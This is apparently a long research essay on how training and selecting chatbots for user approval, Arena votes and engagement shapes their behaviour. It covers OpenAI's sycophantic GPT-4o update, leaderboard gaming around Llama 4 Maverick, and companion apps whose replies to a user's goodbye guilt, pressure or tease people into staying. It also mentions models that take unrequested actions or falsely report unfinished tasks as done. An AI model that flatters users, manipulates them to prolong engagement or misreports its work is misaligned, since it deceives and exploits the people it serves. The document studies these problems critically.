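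OpenAI's rules for the model, the Model Spec, already prohibited sycophancy, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack, so a chatbot that praised a well-meaning user's bad plan would pass them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test and note that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

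OpenAI promised to add such a test to its release process and to treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. These changes directly address the April decision. OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is less reassuring. HH did well on daily return, which is already a longer-term measure than a click. A user who has become dependent on a chatbot may also stay satisfied with it for months.

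In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them. More details may come out through the courts and regulators. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that a coalition of state attorneys general has demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged.

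### Training on side-by-side choices

OpenAI apparently already used user feedback before it added the thumbs signal. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the December Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describe an internal shift toward user feedback and away from professional evaluators. They report that the shift helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and raised the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump".

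The blogger ziyunli quotes further passages from the article, which say that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day and let them choose, and that OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal. People involved in the training said the company called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". The Bradley-Terry model can turn this kind of choice into scores, but the quoted passages don't give OpenAI's formula.

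Early versions of GPT-4o that engineers trained heavily on these signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that training on users' choices makes a model more capable because users prefer the answers of more capable models. Users may still have valued something real that those tests don't measure, such as clarity or warmth, but in that case the daily return rate can't substitute for the tests.

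OpenAI restored GG for its gains in math, science and coding. If training on user choices contributed little to such abilities, most of the gains must have come from other parts of the training, and OpenAI could in principle have kept these gains without the flattery. But that would have required training a new version, and in the last days of April OpenAI could choose only among finished versions.

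Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. But engineers kept relying on them to post-train later updates because GPT-4o had been so successful with users.

### Two steps that accounts often merge

OpenAI used user reactions twice, first in the training reward, which changed the model's weights, and then in choosing which of the finished versions to release, when it picked the one called HH. People often summarize both steps by saying that OpenAI optimized ChatGPT for approval, which leaves out the difference between them.

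How much training and the choice of version each contributed to the sycophancy depends on how sycophantic the rejected versions were. Suppose the previous model flattered users in 20% of its answers, and training produced five candidates with rates of 30, 32, 35, 38 and 50%. Their average is 37%, so training added 17 percentage points. If the company then released the candidate at 50%, its choice added another 13. If all five had been at 50%, the choice would have added nothing. OpenAI has not said how sycophantic the rejected versions were, or which of them it had trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the real split is unknown.

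Training can use far more information about user preferences than a release decision can. Choosing one of five versions conveys at most about 2.3 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A single side-by-side choice conveys up to one bit, and OpenAI collected an enormous number of these through ChatGPT. With that much data, training can adjust how a model answers particular kinds of people on particular subjects, while a release decision can only accept or reject the whole model. The release decision was still more consequential in one respect, because staff had a complete model in front of them and could have decided not to release it.

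The trial was also a poor check on training because both relied on user reactions. If training exaggerates whatever pleases users, a trial that measures what pleases users will tend to rate the exaggerated version highly. The Model Behavior team did pick up the problem, using a check that relied on staff who had their own idea of how ChatGPT should behave. A sycophancy test could have served the same purpose and produced a number to compare with the other results.

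### Selection among variants, or a company pursuing a metric

Several facts are consistent with selection. The candidates differed, users reacted to them differently, and OpenAI chose which one to release based on those reactions. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have asked for more flattery, and the company's written rules forbade it. GG then kept its place because of other traits. Engineers also kept using the LUPO training method because its product had been popular, which again suggests selection. HH is a weaker example because OpenAI withdrew it within days and nothing published shows that any later model was built from it.

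The case for calling this ordinary product optimization is that OpenAI arranged so much of it. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected at the time, asking why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. OpenAI also wrote the training recipes, set the weights of the reward signals, chose which versions to test and overruled its own testers. It could also reverse a release. A few weeks later, it withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

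The second description fits the April update better, because every decision took place inside one company and HH's rise and fall can be explained without mentioning a competitor. Selection is most useful for explaining how a company that measured return visits ended up with flattery, which optimization leaves vague. OpenAI compared whole models on a measure that flattery helped raise, and it had no test that would have counted flattery against a model.

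The influence of competition is easier to see in a later decision by OpenAI. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman responded to Google's progress in December 2025 by declaring a "code red" and telling staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". By then the company knew how using those signals had affected GPT-4o, and Altman believed it had mitigated the worst effects.

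## What does competing for leaderboard votes do to models?

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare models from rival companies, and it publishes the results as a ranking. OpenAI's trials of ChatGPT, by contrast, were private and compared only OpenAI's own models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and then Arena, and a company has run it since 2025.

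### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question, and two models answer side by side. The site draws the models at random and hides their names, so a company's reputation can't sway the vote. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and only then learns which models answered. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues) reported more than 240,000 votes after the first several months. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) put the total at more than 4.2 million by October 2025.

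Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. The ratings use the chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A model rated 100 points above another should therefore win about 64% of their decided battles, and one rated 15 points above should win about 52%.

Developers had good reasons to care about these ratings. Multiple-choice exams are a poor measure of how well a model handles open-ended requests, and a model can memorize their questions, whereas Arena's visitors ask new ones every day. Companies began to quote their ratings in product announcements. According to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025), people were using the scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment by April 2025.

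An Arena vote still differs from a customer's choice of product. Voting is free, and the average conversation lasts only 1.3 turns, so few voters have time to tire of a model's manner. The voters also differ from typical users. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of the English-language battles Caoui studied, while their share of ChatGPT's general traffic fell from 12% to about 5% between 2024 and 2025. In one public sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of people asked about *Star Trek* and nobody mentioned Chaucer.

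### Private tests and published scores

The most detailed criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined records of two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to visitors less often than its rivals'.

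"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers entered many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under anonymous names, compared their scores, and published only the one they preferred. It traced 27 versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. No academic laboratory tested any private versions in that period.

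Battles also give developers data, because a developer that serves its own model to the site receives every question visitors ask that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with public weights had together received 29.7%. Part of the gap arose because the site showed some models far more often than others. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a model from the startup Reka was 3.3%.

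To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7% and the 70% copy won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Training on Arena data made the model better at producing answers to Arena questions that GPT-4o preferred, but did not increase its general knowledge.

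LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025, counting image models. LMArena also objected that the training experiment involved no human votes. That is true, but the ranking produced by those 500 questions correlates very closely with Arena's own.

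LMArena and the researchers disagree about open models' share of the leaderboard mostly because they count different models as open. LMArena accused the researchers of putting the share at 8.8%, when it said the correct figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only models whose makers publish their training code and data as well as their weights. Adding the 29.7% for models that publish only their weights brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's.

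Neither side denied that a developer could test many versions and publish the score of one. They disagreed about how much this helps.

### Picking the luckiest version

If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model, their ratings will still differ because each is based on a limited number of votes. The standard error measures the typical size of this random variation. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the highest of the ten ratings will exceed the versions' true rating by about 1.54 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 10 points, which takes roughly 1,200 decided votes per version, the developer gains about 15 points by publishing only the top score.

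| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The excess grows slowly after the first few versions. The winning version has the same true quality as the others, so new votes will on average bring its rating back down. After another 1,200 votes, half of its votes will have come after it was chosen, and the 15-point excess will have shrunk to about 8.

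Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who may keep the better of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

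The two sides' estimates of the total gain were much further apart. LMArena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size, since a rough calculation gives about 14 points if every version receives 3,000 votes and ties are ignored. The researchers' simulation produced far larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely to spread the versions' scores.

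The simulation, however, allowed the versions to differ in how much voters really liked them, and such differences behave quite unlike luck. Suppose the true ratings of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The spread of the observed ratings is then the square root of 20² + 10², or about 22 points, and the top score will lie about 34 points above the average version. The share of that lead that is real is

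20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

so about 27 of the 34 points will survive however many new votes come in. In another of the Cohere tests, two versions of a larger model that had both looked good internally scored 1097 and 1059. That gap is more than twice its standard error, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

LMArena regards gains of this kind as legitimate, on the grounds that the site is helping developers find their best models. Whether they are the best depends on why voters liked them, since a version may win because its answers are more accurate or because they are longer and more cheerful. After the dispute, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Fresh votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but they will confirm an advantage from length or cheerfulness as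 readily as one from accuracy.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. That score ranked second, but the Maverick that people could download was a different version, and testers soon noticed that it behaved differently. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, called the move "sneaky" and criticized Meta for not releasing the model behind its main marketing claim.

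LMArena then published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Maverick. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) described its answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the two versions on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the experimental version showed a trait more strongly almost every time. It scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italic text, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for complimenting the user's question. The two versions hardly differed on refusing questions or on harmful content.

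In an example from Surge AI, the experimental Maverick was asked what time it was and answered with a series of bulleted options with bold text and emojis. Surge AI sells human-made training data, so it has an interest in criticizing free votes.

LMArena added the released version to the site, and by April 12 it ranked 32nd. The drop of thirty places is less significant than it sounds, because many of the models in between had nearly the same score and the order was sometimes odd. The older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example.

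Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customized entries, and the entry's full name contained the word "Experimental". LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and tightened its policy.

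Luck can't explain the episode, because picking the best of 27 equal versions would have gained Meta about 20 points but wouldn't have produced two models with such different styles. Nobody outside Meta has seen the scores of its 27 private entries, so it is impossible to say how much of its result came from training for votes and how much from choosing among those entries.

### What voters reward

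Arena's operators had known for some time that style affected the votes. In August 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model. The odds that A beats B then depend on a − b + g · z instead of a − b alone, where z is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and g is the weight that voters give to that feature. The regression estimates g and the models' scores together from all the battles.

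For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 counts as a large difference (0.33), while 520 tokens against 500 counts as almost none (0.02). Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, and A's extra length accounts for 0.25 of that gap. Correcting for length leaves a gap of 0.16, so we would expect A to win only 54% of the time if both wrote answers of the same length.

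With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length affected votes far more than headings, lists or bold type did.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added tone and emojis to the correction. Length was again the strongest factor, with a weight of 0.238 against 0.029 for headings. A very positive tone had about the same weight as headings, and answers in that tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Insulting answers could also do well, probably because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them.

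The number of emojis had a weight of −0.004, practically zero. Yet according to Caoui, the share of Arena answers containing an emoji rose from 2% in mid-2024 to 15% a year later. Emojis may have spread because they tend to accompany the friendly tone that voters did like. Developers could also have added them on purpose, either because they believed emojis helped win votes or for customers who never visit Arena.

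These weights come from comparing answers that differed in many ways at once, so they don't prove that length or cheerfulness caused the votes. If a longer answer contains a useful explanation, the correction removes some real quality along with the padding. The correction can also remove too little. Correcting for length and formatting moved the experimental Maverick only from second place to fifth, far above the released version's 32nd. Chen and colleagues report that the model fell when they also corrected for tone. Its remaining lead may have come partly from better content and partly from habits that the correction doesn't count, such as complimenting the question.

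Voters sometimes get facts wrong. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred an answer that had invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. If voters were wrong that often, they would do worse than coin tosses, which is hard to reconcile with the better evidence that they favor capable models. The 52% figure probably reflects which votes Surge AI sampled and how it judged them as much as voters' mistakes.

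### People agree on ability and differ on style

The better evidence comes from Caoui, an economist who treated Arena's votes as a record of consumer demand. The study used 241,768 battles from the summer of 2024 and from April through July 2025. Caoui used the English-language battles to estimate how much voters valued features of an answer such as length, formatting, readability and tone, and allowed those values to vary by person and type of question. Caoui accounted for the model's ability separately, mainly through its scores on standard tests.

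Voters generally preferred models with higher test scores, and their tastes diverged mostly over style. For instance, they liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code but disliked it in most answers that gave practical guidance. Tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or guidance. Voters also preferred confident answers to tentative ones, which is worrying if the tentative answer was the honest one.

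Caoui then estimated that users were between 38% and 54% better off with the models of July 2025 than with those of July 2024, depending on whether they picked the best model for each question or stayed with a single company. That gain is worth $37 to $53 a month, based on a survey in which Americans valued their use of language models at $98 a month. Better ability accounted for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% of the gain in coding. In practical guidance, tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44–47% of the gain.

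These results suggest that Arena rewarded ability more than style. A developer that wanted more votes could get most of them by building a more capable model. Style still had a substantial effect, and it is much easier to change. A little more post-training can make a finished model chattier but can't make it much better at mathematics. A company rushing to launch would therefore be tempted to work on style, even if ability mattered more to voters.

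The estimates are also limited by their reliance on votes, because this kind of analysis counts whatever people choose as a benefit to them. A flattering answer that misled the voter would count as a gain, and the Meta study of warranted and unwarranted agreement suggests that Arena's voters tend to favor such answers.

### Did the ranking change the models people use?

The experimental Maverick's style won votes, but Meta released Llama 4 without that model or its style, so it had little chance to change anything. In Lewontin's terms, it was a successful variant with no known offspring. The episode is a clear case of product optimization, although Meta, unlike OpenAI in its April update, optimized an advertisement more than a product.

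Models that the public could use, however, drifted broadly in the direction voters liked. Between the two periods in Caoui's data, the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens, and its number of bold passages rose from 6 to 18. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and assertive answers also became more common. The population-level argument implies this kind of drift when many firms compete for the same votes.

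But Arena wasn't the only possible cause. OpenAI was also training on the choices of ChatGPT users, who may like the same things as Arena voters, and newer models may write longer answers partly because they can give more information. The trends also differed between companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta models became more upbeat with each generation, while Anthropic's models hardly changed in tone and their answers stayed comparatively short. OpenAI's models also became easier to read, while Anthropic's became harder to read. If competition for votes had forced one style on every company, these differences should have narrowed.

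Leaderboards put developers who didn't compete for votes at a disadvantage. In the summer of 2024, a company's terse models would rank below weaker but wordier ones, and investors and journalists who saw that ranking might never look at the corrected table. No developer could remove this disadvantage by changing its own measure of success, because someone else controlled the ranking, but each could still decide how much a few places mattered.

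### Arena in late 2026

Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualized revenue grew from $30 million to more than $100 million over the same months. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes this revenue to paid evaluations and says that every major laboratory uses the leaderboard. The public battles continue, and the ranking influences funding, launches and publicity, according to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

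Since September 2025, Arena has sold developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform, based on its visitors' feedback. These analyses may reduce the inequality between firms that had plenty of Arena data and firms that had little, at least among those that can pay. They also give every customer better information about what voters like, which makes it easier to train models to win votes.

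Arena now measures factual accuracy and performance on longer tasks as well as user preference. In October it added a ranking for alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what people want from it. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the ranking covers taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely reporting that a task is finished. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary table, with Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place and Claude Fable in ninth.

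Arena can therefore change what the whole field competes for without a law or an agreement among developers, whereas nobody in an open market decides what customers will reward. If buyers take the alignment table seriously, developers will have a commercial reason to make their models honest about unfinished work, as they once had a reason to make answers longer. They will also have a reason to look for ways to score well without making their models honest, and Arena, which has to catch them, earns its revenue by selling evaluations to the firms it ranks.

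## What does training for engagement do to companion chatbots?

Arena's visitors usually vote after a question or two. Companion chatbots, which companies offer as friends, partners or fictional characters, depend on people who come back for weeks. Their developers therefore care more about how long people stay and whether they return than about which answer people say they prefer. Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, has described training for engagement in unusual detail.

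### How companion apps make money

Companion apps earn money from some mix of advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads, and every app except Flourish, a wellness app, sold premium extras. Replika relies on subscriptions, which bring in $24–30 million a year from about two million monthly users, according to the research firm Sacra.

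An app with ads earns more the longer people chat. A subscription costs the same however much someone uses it, but people who stop opening an app eventually cancel. Companies therefore watch both session length and retention, the share of new users who are still active after a given number of days.

Companion chatbots can be a large business. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart, Xingye, brought in more than 60% of the 2024 income of their owner, the Shanghai AI company MiniMax, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). Average use of the two apps was reportedly more than 70 minutes a day, according to company documents cited in IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026).

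Longer conversations also cost money, because the company pays for the computation behind every reply. Engagement therefore helps a company survive only if it brings in more than the extra replies cost. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion platforms, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 despite having what it called "a large and engaged user base". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, but its monthly revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million. The company also blamed potential legal liabilities and its dealings with regulators.

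### Chai's experiments of 2023

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai trained chatbots for engagement a few months after ChatGPT came out. The models were tiny by today's standards, but the paper explains each step of the method and reports its effect on real users.

Chai started with GPT-J, an open model, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. The next problem was to find out which replies users found engaging. Instead of paying people to rank them, Irvine and colleagues derived proxy labels from what users did in the app:

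- *Continuation.* A reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting after it. In the simplest version, only the last reply in a conversation counted as a failure. In a later version, the last two did.
- *Retry.* Users could press a button to get a different reply. A reply counted as a failure if the user pressed it.
- *Star rating.* The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

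Irvine and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict these labels. Given the recent conversation and a possible reply, it estimated the probability that the reply would earn the good label. A Bradley-Terry reward model, by contrast, learns from pairs of answers.

The chatbot wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app sent the user the one with the highest score. This leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged but can still alter its manner considerably. Suppose one reply in ten ends with a question, and the reward model always ranks such replies first. The chance that at least one of four candidates ends with a question is

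1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

so users would see a question at the end of 34% of replies instead of 10%. With eight candidates, the figure would be 57%. A kind of reply that the chatbot never writes would still never appear, however much users might like it.

Chai ran a 30-day A/B test of the method on new users. One group got the chatbot without a reward model, and the other groups got it with reward models that predicted different labels. The table shows the changes relative to the first group.

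| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, a 30.3% increase would bring the share to about 13%.

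The label that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The 12.6-point gap in retention between the first two rows is about twice its margin of error, so it is probably real, but the smaller gap between the second and third rows could be chance. A company that optimizes for either conversation length or retention may therefore get much less of the other.

Star ratings were a weak guide to engagement. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. Avoiding replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, still far less than was possible with the continuation label. Companies that want engagement therefore have a practical reason to train on users' behavior instead of their ratings.

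Behavioral labels have their own flaw. The continuation label counts the end of every conversation as a failure, even if the user had to go to bed. A reply that wishes the user good night will usually be the last one, so training pushes the reward model to score it low.

The paper is unfinished in places, with placeholders such as "X%" left unfilled. Its abstract gives the increase in conversation length as up to 70%, but the highest figure in its tables is 51%. The retention results are more reliable because they come from randomized groups and have stated margins of error.

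Irvine and colleagues also found that training the reward model on ten times as much conversation data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times as large added only 5. An app with many users can therefore train a better reward model, which helps it keep them.

### From choosing replies to changing the model

At first, Chai used its users' reactions only to choose among finished replies, which left the chatbot itself unchanged. According to a timeline published by the company, in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning to make its model less likely to produce replies that ended a session. In December 2023 it doubled the number of candidate replies to eight. Later training on users' preferences raised engagement by 20% in March 2024, and a newer reinforcement learning method added 15% a year later. In November 2025 the company began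 using larger models in this work, with the stated goal of increasing "user revenue and screentime". It says that both rose by 25% after it deployed two such models in December.

The timeline is marketing and doesn't give margins of error or define engagement, so its percentages are much weaker evidence than the 2023 trial. The timeline is better evidence of Chai's goals. For nearly three years, the company named session length, retention, screen time and revenue as its targets and changed the model's weights to increase them.

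Chai also found that engagement didn't require the most capable model. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined three small models by picking one at random to write each reply. In a trial on Chai's users, the mixture had higher engagement and retention than OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and used about a twentieth of the computation per reply. The small models had an advantage because Chai had fine-tuned them on conversations and paired them with its reward model, whereas it used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface. Still, the result contrasts with Chatbot Arena, where ability counted for more than style. People who want company or a story may care little about how well a chatbot does mathematics.

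Developers of general assistants have adopted similar methods. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) looked for reactions that predicted whether new users of the Meta AI assistant would still be active in their second week. "Love" reactions predicted this better than thumbs up did, and Meta trained a reward model on them. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but it found only a correlation. People who already like an assistant may both react warmly and come back, so training it to attract more love reactions might not bring anyone back.

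### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

In three sets of chats with chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found that people said goodbye before leaving in 11–23% of conversations, and more often in longer ones. Someone who says goodbye has already decided to leave, so the chatbot's reply is a good place to look for tactics that keep people longer than they want to stay.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times for each app and recorded the chatbot's reply to the goodbye. By their count, the reply was emotionally manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, which they had included because they expected it to behave differently, produced no manipulative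 replies.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and 13% described holding the user back, sometimes physically. The category is broad enough to include remarks a friend might make without manipulating anyone, such as "You're leaving already?", so the 37.4% is not a rate of coercion.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative replies to a goodbye keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five kinds of manipulative reply, and people could leave or go on chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with one of these endings, imagined that they used the app, and rated on a 100-point scale how much they would want to stop using it.

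| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 70 |

All five kinds of reply kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. The hint was the most effective, keeping them for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16. They stayed out of curiosity, and the hint did not increase their enjoyment. In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

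Needy or controlling replies made people want to leave the app for good, but the hint did not. A company that trained its chatbot only for longer sessions might end up with all five tactics. If it also trained for retention, it would have reason to remove the pleas and threats, but it would probably keep the hint, because users don't seem to hold it against the app.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as they would with another person. An app that only counts messages would record these replies as engagement.

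The participants were paid adults who had no relationship with the chatbot, and nobody tracked whether real users cancelled. A lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year might react more strongly to a plea, or might have learned to ignore it.

### Trained, written or borrowed from fiction?

The study doesn't show why the apps produced these replies. De Freitas and colleagues audited the finished apps and could not see how developers had trained or instructed them. They name model optimization, developers' prompts and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes.

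Training is a plausible cause of the manipulative replies. A reward model that learned from Chai's continuation label would tend to score a reply that keeps the conversation going above a simple good night. But among the five apps that produced manipulative replies, Chai had the lowest rate, even though its training against ending sessions is the best documented. Its use of other labels and its retention tests may have weeded out clingy replies. The rates also may not be strictly comparable, because the researchers started Chai's conversations through an API but picked popular on-screen characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI.

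Developers could also have written the behavior into the chatbots' instructions. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies, but not that the other developers asked for them, since Flourish may also differ in its underlying model and in the kind of conversation it encourages.

Training on fiction could have the same effect without anyone intending it. Chai fine-tuned its early chatbot on novels, where characters often protest when someone leaves. One reply from the audit described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm, with the action written between asterisks, as is common in online role-play. This style may have come from such texts or from the person who created the character.

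A developer could separate these causes with two tests. It could run the same character on a model before and after training for engagement and compare the number of manipulative goodbyes, then keep the model fixed and vary the character's description. Developers can do this easily, but outsiders would need access to both versions of the model.

### Characters that users create

On many companion apps, users invent the characters. PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million of them, and Character.AI advertises millions. Chai users can share the characters they make and find those made by people they follow, according to Chowdhry in *CHAI AI Surpasses $80 Million ARR At $2.4 Billion Estimated Valuation*. Irvine and colleagues distinguish a character from the chatbot, the model that plays it. Each character is the same model with a prompt that specifies the role and situation.

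User-made chatbot characters satisfy Lewontin's condition of variation far better than base models do. A platform has millions of characters written by many unconnected people, and anyone can add another in minutes. Companies each release only a few base models a year, and every one takes a great deal of work.

Differential propagation is less certain. Popular characters get more conversations when a platform puts them on its front screen, but this counts as propagation only if creators imitate them. Creators who want an audience have an incentive to do so. Popularity also depends partly on luck, since a character that happens to do well early gets a better position and then does better still.

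Whether a trait spreads among companion characters depends partly on how faithfully creators copy it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of characters are possessive, and that each of them inspires two imitations while every other character inspires one. If all the imitations keep the original's manner, possessive characters will make up 0.2/1.1, or 18%, of the next generation. If only half of the imitations of possessive characters keep the trait, the share will be 0.1/1.1, or 9%, so the trait will become slightly rarer even though possessive characters are imitated twice as often. A list of the most popular characters therefore could not establish that a trait is spreading without evidence of which characters people copied and which traits the imitations kept.

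The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues also selected among prompts for a single model, but the experimenters copied the prompts. Users could do this on a character platform, though it is unclear how often they do, and the audit of goodbyes didn't examine it.

Selection without a single chooser is therefore more plausible for characters than for base models, but it is less well documented which characters were based on which. A developer usually knows which of its models came from which, while a character's creator may start from a popular character, a television series or nothing.

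The platform also keeps a good deal of control, since it chooses the ranking rule and the model that plays every character, and it can delete characters. In the press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), Chai's chief executive says the company cannot let any user produce content that spoils the experience for others. If possessive characters multiplied, the platform could stop showing them without having to persuade competitors to do the same.

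Costs, lawsuits and app stores, as well as engagement, determine which companion apps survive. Apple removed Talkie from its App Store in November 2026, citing sexual content, although its users spent long hours on it. Character.AI is looking for a buyer and will shut its platform down if it finds no suitable bid, according to its statement *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

### Heavy use and well-being

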